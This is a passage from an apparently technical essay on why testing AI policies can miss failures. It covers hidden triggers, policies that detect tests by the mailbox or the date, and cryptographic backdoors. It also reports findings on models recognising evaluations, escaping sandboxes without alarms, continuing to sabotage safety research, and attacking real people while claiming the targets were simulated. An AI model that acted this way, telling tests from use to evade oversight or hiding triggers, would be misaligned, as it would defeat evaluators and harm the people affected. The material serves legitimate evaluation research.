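The proof chooses the policy by a coin flip. On heads, the policy never fails. On tails, it fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs (reading each input as a binary number), starting at a random place. For example, with 40-bit inputs and M = 0, tails means a single failure, and the theorem covers up to 2^38 questions, about 275 billion. A fixed plan of that length finds the failure with probability at most 1/4. Otherwise it sees only safe answers, exactly as it would on heads. If the evaluator concludes from such answers that there are no failures, it is wrong with probability at least 1/2 times 3/4, or 3/8. If it concludes anything else, it is wrong whenever the coin lands heads, which is half of the time. Both probabilities exceed 1/3, and Yao's principle extends the result to randomised plans.

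The same argument works for larger M, because no estimate can be within M of both 0 and 2M + 1. The circuits can be small because they only have to compare the input with the interval's two fixed endpoints.

At 1,000 questions a second, asking 275 billion questions takes almost nine years. Eight-character codes would take about 17 million times as long. Yet a few lines of text could describe the whole circuit, so even a policy known to be simple can be hard to test from outside.

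Tolerating some error does not change much either. With M = 1,000,000, about 137,000 questions are not enough to distinguish a policy that never fails from one that fails on two million consecutive inputs. Random tests find a failure set of that size with probability 2/3 after about 604,000 draws, so choosing the questions well can reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of four or five.

### Hidden failures and the gap between testing and use

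Srivastava proves a limit for adaptive evaluators by scattering the failures instead of putting them in an interval. A random *hash function* gives every input a number between 0 and 1, and the policy fails on the inputs whose number is below ε. The function is a polynomial with m random coefficients, so its values on any m inputs are independent. Earlier answers therefore give no information about whether the policy fails on the next input, and the probability that m questions find any failure is at most mε. So for any adaptive evaluator, there is some policy for which the evaluator's estimate of the risk in use has an expected error of at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), where L is again the difference in average loss between failing and other inputs.

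With ε = 0.0001, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, this bound is only 0.0000225, about a thousandth of the 0.023 that Srivastava's bound gave for passive evaluators. Each input has the same probability ε of being in the failure set, so the set's average probability in use is also ε, whatever the use distribution is. An evaluator who asks no questions and reports the risk of a safe policy is therefore off by only 0.0001 on average. As Srivastava notes, this construction cannot make failures rare in tests but common in use, so the paper uses cryptography to create that gap.

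This is also possible without cryptography. The averaging argument assumes that the use distribution is fixed before anyone draws the failure set, but a fraudster who knows the trigger chooses inputs afterwards and can send only triggers. The risk in use is then 1 for the tampered assistant and 0 for a safe one, while the evaluator sees the same answers from both with probability at least 1 − mε. As with random tests, the larger of the two expected errors is therefore at least half that probability, (1 − mε)/2, or 0.45 in the example.

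### Policies that a few questions can settle

The evaluator can do much better when it knows more about the possible failures. Suppose the assistant pays invoices without checking them once they reach some unknown threshold between one euro and a million. The evaluator tries 500,000 euros. If the assistant fails, the threshold is at or below that amount, and otherwise it is above. This method, called *binary search*, halves the range with each question and finds the exact threshold in 20 questions. With random samples, the evaluator needed 369 to locate a threshold with 1% error and 95% confidence. If it knows how invoice amounts are distributed, it can achieve the same accuracy with certainty by choosing seven questions.

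Parity functions are a less obvious example, which Wu and colleagues mention as a class that random tests can certify. A *parity function* adds up certain bits of the input and outputs 1 if the sum is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. To see why, we can pick a bit that only one of them uses and pair up the inputs that differ only in that bit. Flipping the bit changes one function's output but not the other's, so the functions disagree on exactly one input in each pair.

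If the correct answers follow one parity function and the policy is known to compute some parity function, a wrong policy errs on half of all inputs. The probability that k random tests all miss the error is 2^−k, which is about one in a million for 20 tests. An evaluator who chooses its questions can find out which bits the policy uses by testing each of the 40 inputs that contain a single 1.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows that if a model's output is a weighted sum of known features, without noise, an evaluator can recover all the weights exactly from as many well-chosen queries as there are features. In its simulations with noise, the error rate fell to nearly zero once queries outnumbered features.

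### What makes a class of policies easy to test

To be certain that a policy has no failures, an evaluator needs a list of inputs that includes at least one failure of every unsafe policy in the class. For threshold policies, the largest payment is enough. For policies that fail wherever some parity function outputs 1, the 40 inputs with a single 1 are enough. For policies that fail on only one input, the list must contain every input.

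VC dimension does not predict the length of this list, because parity functions have a much higher VC dimension than single exceptions but are far easier to test. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) uses a more suitable measure, the *star number*. It is the largest number s for which the class contains a function and s variants of it, and there are s inputs such that each variant differs from the original function on exactly one of them, with a different input for each variant. A policy that never fails, together with policies that each fail on a different single input, fits this definition.

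| Where a policy on 40-bit inputs may fail | VC dimension | Star number | Questions needed to be certain there is no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From some input upward | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wherever some parity function outputs 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| On at most one input | 1 | 2^40 | 2^40 |
| On any set of inputs | 2^40 | 2^40 | 2^40 |

Hanneke and Yang study learners who choose which examples to have labelled. Suppose the class of functions the learner considers contains the true one, and the labels contain no errors. If the class has a finite star number, the number of labels needed grows only like log(1/ε) as the permitted error rate ε shrinks. If the star number is infinite, the number of labels needed grows at least like 1/ε, about as fast as with random samples.

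A modest assumption can move a class from the hard group to the easy one. Intervals on a line have an infinite star number because they can shrink to a single point. If every interval covers at least a share w of the line, the star number is about 2/w. With w = 1%, a grid of about 100 evenly spaced questions is sure to hit the interval, and two binary searches then find its ends. So an evaluator gets a guarantee if it can justify a minimum size for the failure region, measured over inputs it knows how to arrange.

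These savings depend on the class containing a function that matches the policy on every input. If even the best function in the class errs on a share ν of inputs, Hanneke and Yang show that getting within ε of its error rate can take on the order of dν²/ε² labels, where d is the VC dimension. For thresholds with ν = 1% and ε = 0.01%, that is on the order of 10,000 labels, compared with the 14 that binary search would need if some threshold matched exactly. Also, if an assistant follows a threshold everywhere except on one trigger, binary search will find the threshold but almost certainly miss the trigger.

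The evaluator could first try to check that the policy belongs to the easy class. *Property testing* is the study of how few queries are needed to distinguish functions that have some property from functions that are far from having it, meaning that their outputs would have to change on at least a share ε of inputs to give them the property. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised such a test for parity functions. In each round, the evaluator picks two random inputs, adds them bit by bit (counting 1 + 1 as 0), and checks that the function's output on the sum equals the sum of its two outputs. A parity function always passes, while a function that is far from every parity function fails each round with probability at least ε, so about 3/ε rounds are enough to catch it with 95% probability.

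But a parity function with one exception is close to being a parity function. On 40-bit inputs, each round of this test has at most a three-in-a-trillion chance of querying the exception. Property testers need fewer queries because they ignore differences this small, so passing one bounds the failure rate but does not rule out a trigger.

### Do neural policies have this kind of structure?

A neural network's architecture does not rule out the single-input exceptions that make testing so hard. One neuron can recognise a specific 40-bit code: it adds the bits that should be 1, subtracts those that should be 0, and switches on only if the total reaches the number of ones in the code. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and this example makes that very plausible.

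*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model's flexibility affects audits for discrimination. The auditor measures the difference between the rates at which two groups get a favourable decision. The platform may then replace its model, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the questions already asked. If the model could be any function, the range of possible differences depends only on how many people from each group the auditor asked about, not on which people. Testing 10% of each group reduces the width of the range from 2 to 1.8. Godinot and colleagues call this theorem "No need to aim", and it also applies when the auditor does not know what class of models the platform uses.

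They then tried 500 settings of four kinds of model on three tabular datasets, with random audits covering 10% of each dataset. The better a model could fit random labels, the more room it left for manipulation. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons (simple neural networks) left very little room. On two of the three datasets, the most flexible models left a range of almost 2, so the audit had ruled out almost nothing. They did not test large neural networks, but these can also fit arbitrary labels while remaining accurate on other data. The theory covers any model that can do this for the relevant attributes.

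The limits above concern what a maker could build. Ordinary training may produce failures with much more structure, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts from near misses suggest that it often does. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a way to exploit that structure. Before each round, the auditor trains a model on the results so far to predict which group of cases the system handles worst, then samples from that group. If the system doesn't seem to do badly on any sufficiently large group, the auditor explores more widely. The statistical conclusions remain valid even though each test depends on earlier answers, but the method's usefulness depends on how well its strategy finds failures. If the only failure is an isolated trigger, earlier results don't help the model predict where it is.

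Past errors can also mislead an auditor about what to sample next. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulates a case in which the quantity of interest shifts while all the records visible to the auditor stay the same. With about 100 audits per run, sampling guided by past errors had a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89% of the time, compared with 94% for uniform sampling. The case was built to be difficult, but a maker who knows the auditor's method could also build such a case.

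Choosing tests based on how inputs arise in deployment is more reliable than guessing from past errors. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies predictive models that stand in for experiments when choosing among candidate designs. The important errors are those about the candidate the model selects, which uniform sampling rarely tests. An audit that repeated the selection and tested the winner distinguished safe models from harmful ones in every case. A guarantee calibrated on random candidates held for new random candidates, but in some configurations it failed for up to 99% of the winners. The company with the invoice assistant could apply this approach by collecting real invoices from its new markets.

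An evaluator that suspects certain kinds of failure can use half of its m tests to look for them and draw the other half at random from the test distribution. If the random tests show no failures, it can still conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is at most 6/m.

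## What if the policy can tell a test from real use?

Random and chosen tests both rely on the assistant handling a test invoice as it would handle the same invoice in use. Suppose all test invoices arrive through one mailbox, and the assistant can see the mailbox's address. If it checks suppliers only when it sees that address, it passes every test but pays fraudulent invoices in use. Training could produce such an assistant by rewarding careful checks only in that mailbox.

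Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about policies whose behaviour may depend on the interaction so far and on a signal, meaning anything the policy can observe that is correlated with testing, such as the mailbox address. Two different hypotheses about how a policy behaves across all possible interactions are *normatively indistinguishable* when they give the same probability to every set of results the evaluator could see.

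The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only in a finite set of interactions, that some possible policies react to the signal, and that two possible policies agree in all the tested interactions but differ elsewhere. No test of behaviour can then distinguish those two policies. Good results therefore show only that the policy belongs to an *equivalence class*, the set of all policies that would have produced the same results, and some of these may be unsafe in use.

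The proof is short because the third assumption already guarantees two policies that agree in every test. The result's practical importance depends on whether real systems satisfy that assumption. If they do, the evaluator is worse off than with a hidden reference code. Enough questions would eventually find the code, but sending more invoices through the test mailbox never helps.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. Guardrails always flank the bridge in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always takes the safe path. The other takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 episodes each, the agents failed at similar rates in tests (0.009% and 0.008%), but in use the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language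 model to give one label when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced deployment. It did this perfectly on new prompts, so such policies are easy to train, but it mostly failed when the announcements were reworded.

### A guarantee that holds for every policy

A policy can only react to a difference that it can observe. The total variation distance between tests and use therefore limits how far the policy's failure rate can rise, as it did for the invoice assistant's failure set. For this to hold, the distance must cover everything the policy sees: the invoice, its instructions, the mailbox and the date. The limit also holds for policies that answer partly at random. If the policy sees input z with probability P(z) in a test and Q(z) in use, and answers it unsafely with probability f(z), the failure rate rises by the sum of (Q(z) − P(z))f(z) over all z. This sum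 is largest, and equals the total variation distance, when f(z) is 1 wherever Q(z) exceeds P(z) and 0 everywhere else.

After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the failure rate in tests is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the distance between the test and use distributions is 0.02, the failure rate in use is therefore at most 2.1%. This limit holds for every policy, including one that knows both distributions exactly and tries to exploit them. Unlike the limit based on B, it also holds when some inputs in use never occur in tests.

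Nobody can improve the guarantee without a further assumption. If 2% of real invoices have some feature that no test invoice has, an assistant can pass every test and fail on all of that 2%. For a company with a million invoices, a failure rate of up to 2.1% means up to 21,000 wrongful payments.

Santos-Grueiro gives a related bound that depends on I, the *mutual information* between what the policy sees and whether it is in a test. I is 0 if the policy learns nothing about whether it is in a test, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it can always tell, assuming tests and real use are equally likely. The distance between the policy's actions in tests and its actions in use is at most √(2I). The bound is below 0.02 only if I is below 0.0002, and if I exceeds 0.5, the bound is above 1 and rules out nothing. The bound also covers only how often the policy takes each action. An assistant that pays the genuine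 half of the invoices in tests and the fraudulent half in use takes the action "pay" equally often in both, so an evaluator has to compare inputs and actions together.

The company can make the distance between tests and real use small by letting the assistant decide on every real invoice and having an accountant hold and check a random sample of the payments before they are sent. The assistant cannot know which payments the accountant will hold, so the distance is zero when the assistant makes its decision.

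But the assistant can see the date. If it behaves well only until 1 January, it passes every test in December, and the distance between December's dated invoices and January's is 1. The company has to keep testing or hide every sign of the date. An agent that works in many steps can also investigate whether it is being tested, for instance by checking whether an earlier payment reached the bank. What it sees then depends on what it does, so the distance has to be measured over the whole exchange. If each step adds at most 0.001 to the distance, whatever happened in earlier steps, fifty steps add at most 0.05.

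### What a classifier can and cannot show

An evaluator who cannot control the distance might try to measure it by training a classifier to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Suppose half of the transcripts are tests, and the classifier labels transcripts "use" with probability q when they come from real use and p when they come from tests. Its accuracy A is (q + 1 − p)/2, so q − p equals 2A − 1. The total variation distance is at least the difference between any event's probabilities in tests and in use, so it is at least 2A − 1. For example, an accuracy of 75% shows that the distance is at least 0.5.

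The guarantee requires an upper limit on the distance, though, and a classifier only gives a lower one. To justify an upper limit of 0.02, the evaluator would have to know that no classifier can exceed 51% accuracy. Even for a single classifier, telling 51% from 50% takes roughly 10,000 transcripts.

A policy may be able to tell tests from real use even when an evaluator fails to train a classifier that can. Suppose someone splits the 2^40 possible reference codes at random into two halves and uses one half for tests and the other for real invoices. The distance between the two distributions is then 1. An evaluator with 1,000 invoices of each kind sees 2,000 codes with no pattern, and the chance that any code appears twice is about two in a million. A classifier trained on these codes does no better than a coin flip on new ones, but a policy that contains the list of test codes can recognise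 every test.

A policy with limited computing power may not be able to use a difference between test inputs and real ones. Suppose programs up to a given size try to tell whether an input comes from a test or from real use, and let γ be the largest amount by which any of them is more likely to answer "use" on real inputs than on test inputs. One such program could run the policy, check its answer, and answer "use" exactly when the policy's answer is unsafe. Its probability of answering "use" is then the policy's failure rate, so if the program is within the size limit, the failure rate in use can exceed the rate in tests by at most γ. This holds even if the total variation distance between test and real inputs is 1. The checker counts towards the program's size, so the limit must be large if unsafe answers are hard to recognise.

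For almost every random split of the codes, programs of up to 12 megabytes achieve a gap of at most about 0.02, because there are far too few of them to match a random list. The full list takes 137 gigabytes, which is less than the weights of the largest language models. If the split is made by a cryptographic function with a short secret key, even a tiny program that contains the key can distinguish the two halves. An evaluator without the key would not find that program, so γ is close to 1 even though every classifier the evaluator tries fails. This requires a colluder who prepares the tests and also helps make the policy.

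The evaluator can in principle put an upper limit on γ if the combined program belongs to a class with a known VC dimension d. This requires on the order of d/γ² transcripts and finding the best classifier in the class. For γ = 0.02, that is about 2,500 transcripts for each unit of VC dimension. The VC dimension of a network with billions of weights can be in the billions, in which case the evaluator would need trillions of transcripts.

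If an evaluator has recorded inputs from real use, a simpler method is to replay them to the policy and look for failures. In a task with many steps, however, the recording stops being realistic as soon as the policy acts differently from the policy that was recorded.

### How often current models recognise tests

"Evaluation awareness" can mean recognising a test, saying so, or acting differently because of it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) study two forms of recognition, a model's propensity to distinguish tests from deployment and its ability to do so. Ability matters most for the worst case, because a policy that can recognise tests may start to use this ability later.

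In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, it rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

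These scores also give a lower limit on the distance. If the distance is t, no classifier can score above 1 − (1 − t)²/2, so the model's score implies a distance of at least 0.41 and the human score implies at least 0.6. The guarantee is useless at distances that large. But the collection included public exam-style benchmarks, which are easy to recognise, so a developer's more realistic tests might be closer to real use.

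In November 2026, OpenAI compared one test with real use for six models. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at the test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real episodes examined from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two rates differ by at least 33.5 percentage points for every model, so if we treat this written suspicion as a classifier, the distance between that test and real use is at least about 0.33. The models also suspected tests during real use, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would also behave well in some real episodes.

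The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release and reported on how hard they are to oversee in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and if it does so equally often in real use, it has not distinguished tests from real use.

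Anthropic's own tests in November gave similar evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and the related model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so checking only for written suspicion can miss some cases. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at internal activations as well as text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of those results, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Its written comments about tests had increased by about 30% compared with Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals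 and different wording in refusals. The number of written comments can therefore rise without much change in how a model reasons about tests.

The AISI results suggest that when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention being tested, this will become weaker evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, as 凤凰网 reports, compared with at most six minutes for previously tested models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, these tests do not measure how often models hide thoughts about being tested unprompted.

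Monitoring only a model's actions can also fail. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they expected.

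### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test affects a policy's behaviour, an evaluator has to change what the policy believes about its situation and see whether it behaves differently. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model mentioned being tested about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Researchers suppressed internal features that represent concepts such as fake or suspicious content while the model ran. It then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

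So recognising tests probably explained part of the model's good behaviour, but not all of it, since the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models with the features suppressed. The intervention is also imprecise. A feature for suspicious content may help a model refuse suspicious requests in real use, so suppressing it could increase misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made the model keep its ethical principles in mind, without any wish to fool the evaluator, but the motive doesn't affect the failure rate in real use.

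The figures for Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

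That omission makes Anthropic's most encouraging result harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much safer, or it may be better at recognizing such scenarios as tests, and we can't tell from these numbers how much each contributed to the drop.

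A policy that believes it is being tested can also behave worse. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

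The researchers then edited the summary of the model's earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person outside the evaluation. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. If the model had attacked because it believed the target was simulated, strong evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. Its remarks about simulation look more like a rationalisation than the cause of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says nothing is real.

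Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight if the policy recognises the test. Suppose, pessimistically, that Mythos 5.2 always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, and that it considers this in 96% of tests. If it passes 3,000 tests, only 120 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in that state is then 2.5%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 tests counted. Even the 2.5% limit assumes that the 120 tests are a fair sample of the situations in real use where it doesn't suspect a test.

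AISI advises similar caution about its tests of whether models continue sabotaging safety research once the sabotage has begun. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, and Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview is therefore willing to do this in at least some situations, but Opus 4.7 might have scored zero partly because it recognized the tests.

Developers' safety arguments have begun to separate pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. For misalignment that depends on context, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that evaluators should measure how capable models are of evading detection,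 including by recognising tests, before deciding how much to trust an alignment assessment. A model could deliberately do badly on such a measurement. Training it to sort labelled transcripts into tests and real use would make this harder, and any increase in accuracy would raise the lower limit on the distance between the two.

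## What if unsafe inputs are easy to recognise but infeasible to find?

An evaluator with enough computers could try all 2^40 reference codes and find the one that the tampered assistant always pays. If it could read the assistant's program, it might find the code there and skip the search. Neither approach works if finding an input that triggers the payment requires solving a hard problem. Suppose the assistant pays any invoice whose comment field contains two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to a particular 617-digit number. The assistant can check an invoice with a single multiplication. The evaluator has to factor the number to write such an invoice, and no published method can do that in a feasible time if the number is the product of two large, well-chosen primes.

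The limit here comes from computing time, and it applies even to an evaluator who has white-box access and understands the policy perfectly. With unlimited computing time, the evaluator could work out the factors from the rule alone. The earlier limits on random tests and chosen questions came instead from how little a policy's answers reveal.

### A policy that waits for the factors

Christiano used a similar example to show how adversarial training could fail. As a reader explains in a comment on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, the model in the example behaves badly when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number from a public factoring competition, and behaves well otherwise. The opponent in adversarial training can't factor RSA-2048, so it never finds an input that makes the model behave badly. The model therefore gets the same score as an otherwise identical model without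 this rule, and more rounds of training don't change that.

The bad behaviour can still appear in use, since someone may publish the factors years later. A malicious maker could also pick two primes, build the rule around their product, and send the primes whenever it wants to trigger the behaviour.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. The evaluator may not even know whether a bad input exists. For example, one commenter on the other post imagined a model that misbehaves on any input whose SHA-512 hash (a 512-bit fingerprint that a standard program computes from any text) is all zeros. Nobody has proved that such an input exists, but if the hash behaves like a random function, about 2^88 of the possible 600-bit inputs hash to all zeros. An evaluator who ignored every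 condition without a proven example would miss this one.

Adversarial training can also mislead evaluators even when it finds some bad inputs. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports that this training can teach models with planted backdoors to recognise their triggers better, without removing the backdoor. An evaluator who only counted failures would see an improvement.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

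Demanding an actual invoice as proof seems too strict, because an evaluator who can read the rule about the factors already knows that the assistant is unsafe. Hubinger develops a proposal of Christiano's in which the adversary only has to supply a *pseudo-input*, which is a description of a class of inputs, such as "an invoice that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A judge, for example a human who can consult the model, then estimates the probability that a matching input will occur in use and the probability that the policy will behave unacceptably if one does. The training penalty is the product of these two probabilities.

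Suppose the judge estimates a 10% chance that the factors will appear in some invoice, and a 99% chance that the assistant would then pay it unchecked. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.099. If both estimates are right, the total probability of unacceptable behaviour is at least 0.099, because this is one of the ways it can happen. The adversary tries to find the description with the largest penalty.

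Christiano's original version needed restrictions on what the adversary could describe. Otherwise the adversary could always describe "an input on which the assistant pays wrongly", and by definition no policy is safe on such inputs. Hubinger's version allows this description, because a judge who knows that the policy is safe will give such inputs a probability near zero. However, the judge then has to work out alone whether any exist.

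The proposal depends on transparency here because the judge can't run the assistant on an invoice that nobody can write. It has to predict the assistant's behaviour from the assistant's internals. To do that, the judge needs to know which conditions the assistant's decisions depend on and what the assistant knows about the world, including knowledge that never shows up in its outputs. If the assistant searches among possible plans, the judge also needs to know what goal guides the search. Hubinger concludes that the judge must know more about the policy than the policy knows about itself.

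Rejecting an opaque policy is fairly easy under this scheme. The judge is uncertain by default, so the adversary only has to suggest a plausible failure that the judge can't rule out. Approving a policy is much harder, because some policy must exist that performs well, behaves acceptably and is transparent enough to convince the judge of both, and training must be able to find it. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and leaves open how to meet it. The judge also relies on help from the model it is judging. One suggested remedy is to get that help from an earlier version that the evaluator already trusts.

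A commenter on the factoring example proposed letting the adversary make small changes inside the model as a shortcut. If a model contains the rule "if you see the factors, misbehave", a small edit turns this into "misbehave". An aligned model should be harder to corrupt this way. But the commenter noted that the test could wrongly flag an aligned model if part of it predicts what a misaligned opponent would do. Another reader replied that a model could implement the rule in such a tangled form that no small edit would trigger the misbehaviour.

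We can sometimes estimate how often a policy misbehaves without finding or describing any bad input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but if we treat the hash as random, the probability of that output is 2^−256.

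One study tested several methods for estimating how often a small language model would pick a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word) as its top choice for the next one. The models had one, two or four layers. The true rates, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the rare token, then corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. Another method, which needed no such input, split the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent and recombined them, so that n real samples gave n² artificial ones. In these tests it worked better than plain random sampling, but the two search methods were the most accurate, and the factoring example would defeat both of them.

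Even a perfect estimate depends on the input distribution. A random string of 1,024 bits is one of the two factors with probability about 2^−1023, so on random strings the correct estimate is practically zero. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deceptive models with a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in use. A catastrophe would then have to be defined so strictly that a model could never cause one by accident.

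### Can the maker hide the condition from someone who reads the weights?

In the factoring example, the evaluator can see that there is a rule. To study whether a maker could also hide the rule's existence, cryptographers use a test in which the evaluator receives a policy produced by either honest or tampered training and must say which. Its *advantage* is how much more often it says "tampered" about tampered policies than about honest ones.

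Tampering is *statistically undetectable* if the two distributions of policies have a total variation distance close to zero, so no evaluator has more than a small advantage, however long it computes. It is *computationally undetectable* if every polynomial-time evaluator has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as the security parameter n (roughly, the size of the puzzle) grows. Either definition can apply to evaluators with black-box or white-box access. White-box undetectability is stronger, because an evaluator with the weights can also run any query.

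| Result | Policies it covers | Evaluator's access | Which evaluators fail | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first result | Any classifier | Black-box | Efficient ones | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second result | Two types of network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Efficient ones | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
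| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks under three restrictions | White-box | All, up to a small advantage | None |

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

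The first result shows that a firm can plant a hidden backdoor in any classifier. No efficient evaluator can find an input on which the original and tampered versions differ, even by querying both. Seeing many triggers doesn't help anyone make a new one. But this result covers only evaluators who query the model without inspecting it, and someone who reads the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor. The second result also rules out detection from the weights and training data, but only for two specific training methods. In this case, the firm uses the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

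These results also limit how well robustness can be certified. Suppose an honest classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input flips its answer. In the tampered version, a small change to any input can flip the answer. An efficient black-box certifier that never approves the tampered version must almost always reject the robust one too, because it cannot tell them apart.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that their backdoor is undetectable even to evaluators with unlimited computing time. The backdoor relies on a secret that lets the network's maker take any input and produce a clearly different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the secret can efficiently find any pair of clearly different inputs whose outputs are nearly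 as close.

The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. It turns a long input into a shorter list of numbers, and training never changes it.
- In the remaining layers, a small change never grows or shrinks by too large a factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the total variation distance between honest and tampered networks is about √(m/n), up to constants and logarithms. With a million inputs and m = 100, that is about 0.01, so the best evaluator would only guess correctly whether a network is honest or tampered about 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrate the method on clothing images with n = 784 and m = 256, which gives a distance of about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little at that size.

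The three conditions exclude most current systems. Language models fail one of them because their first layer is learned. A network that ends in a choice between "pay" and "refuse" fails the second condition because it maps very different inputs to the same answer. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their method on a network that outputs a long list of numbers describing each image.

Their result concerns whether someone tampered with the network, not whether the policy is unsafe. Every tampered network has a pair of inputs with almost identical outputs. An honest network has such a pair with probability at least one minus the total variation distance between the tampered and honest distributions. Nearly all honest networks of this type therefore have the same weakness, and tampering only gives the maker a way to use it. The first result of Goldwasser and colleagues is more troubling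 in this respect, because the honest classifier there may have no such weakness.

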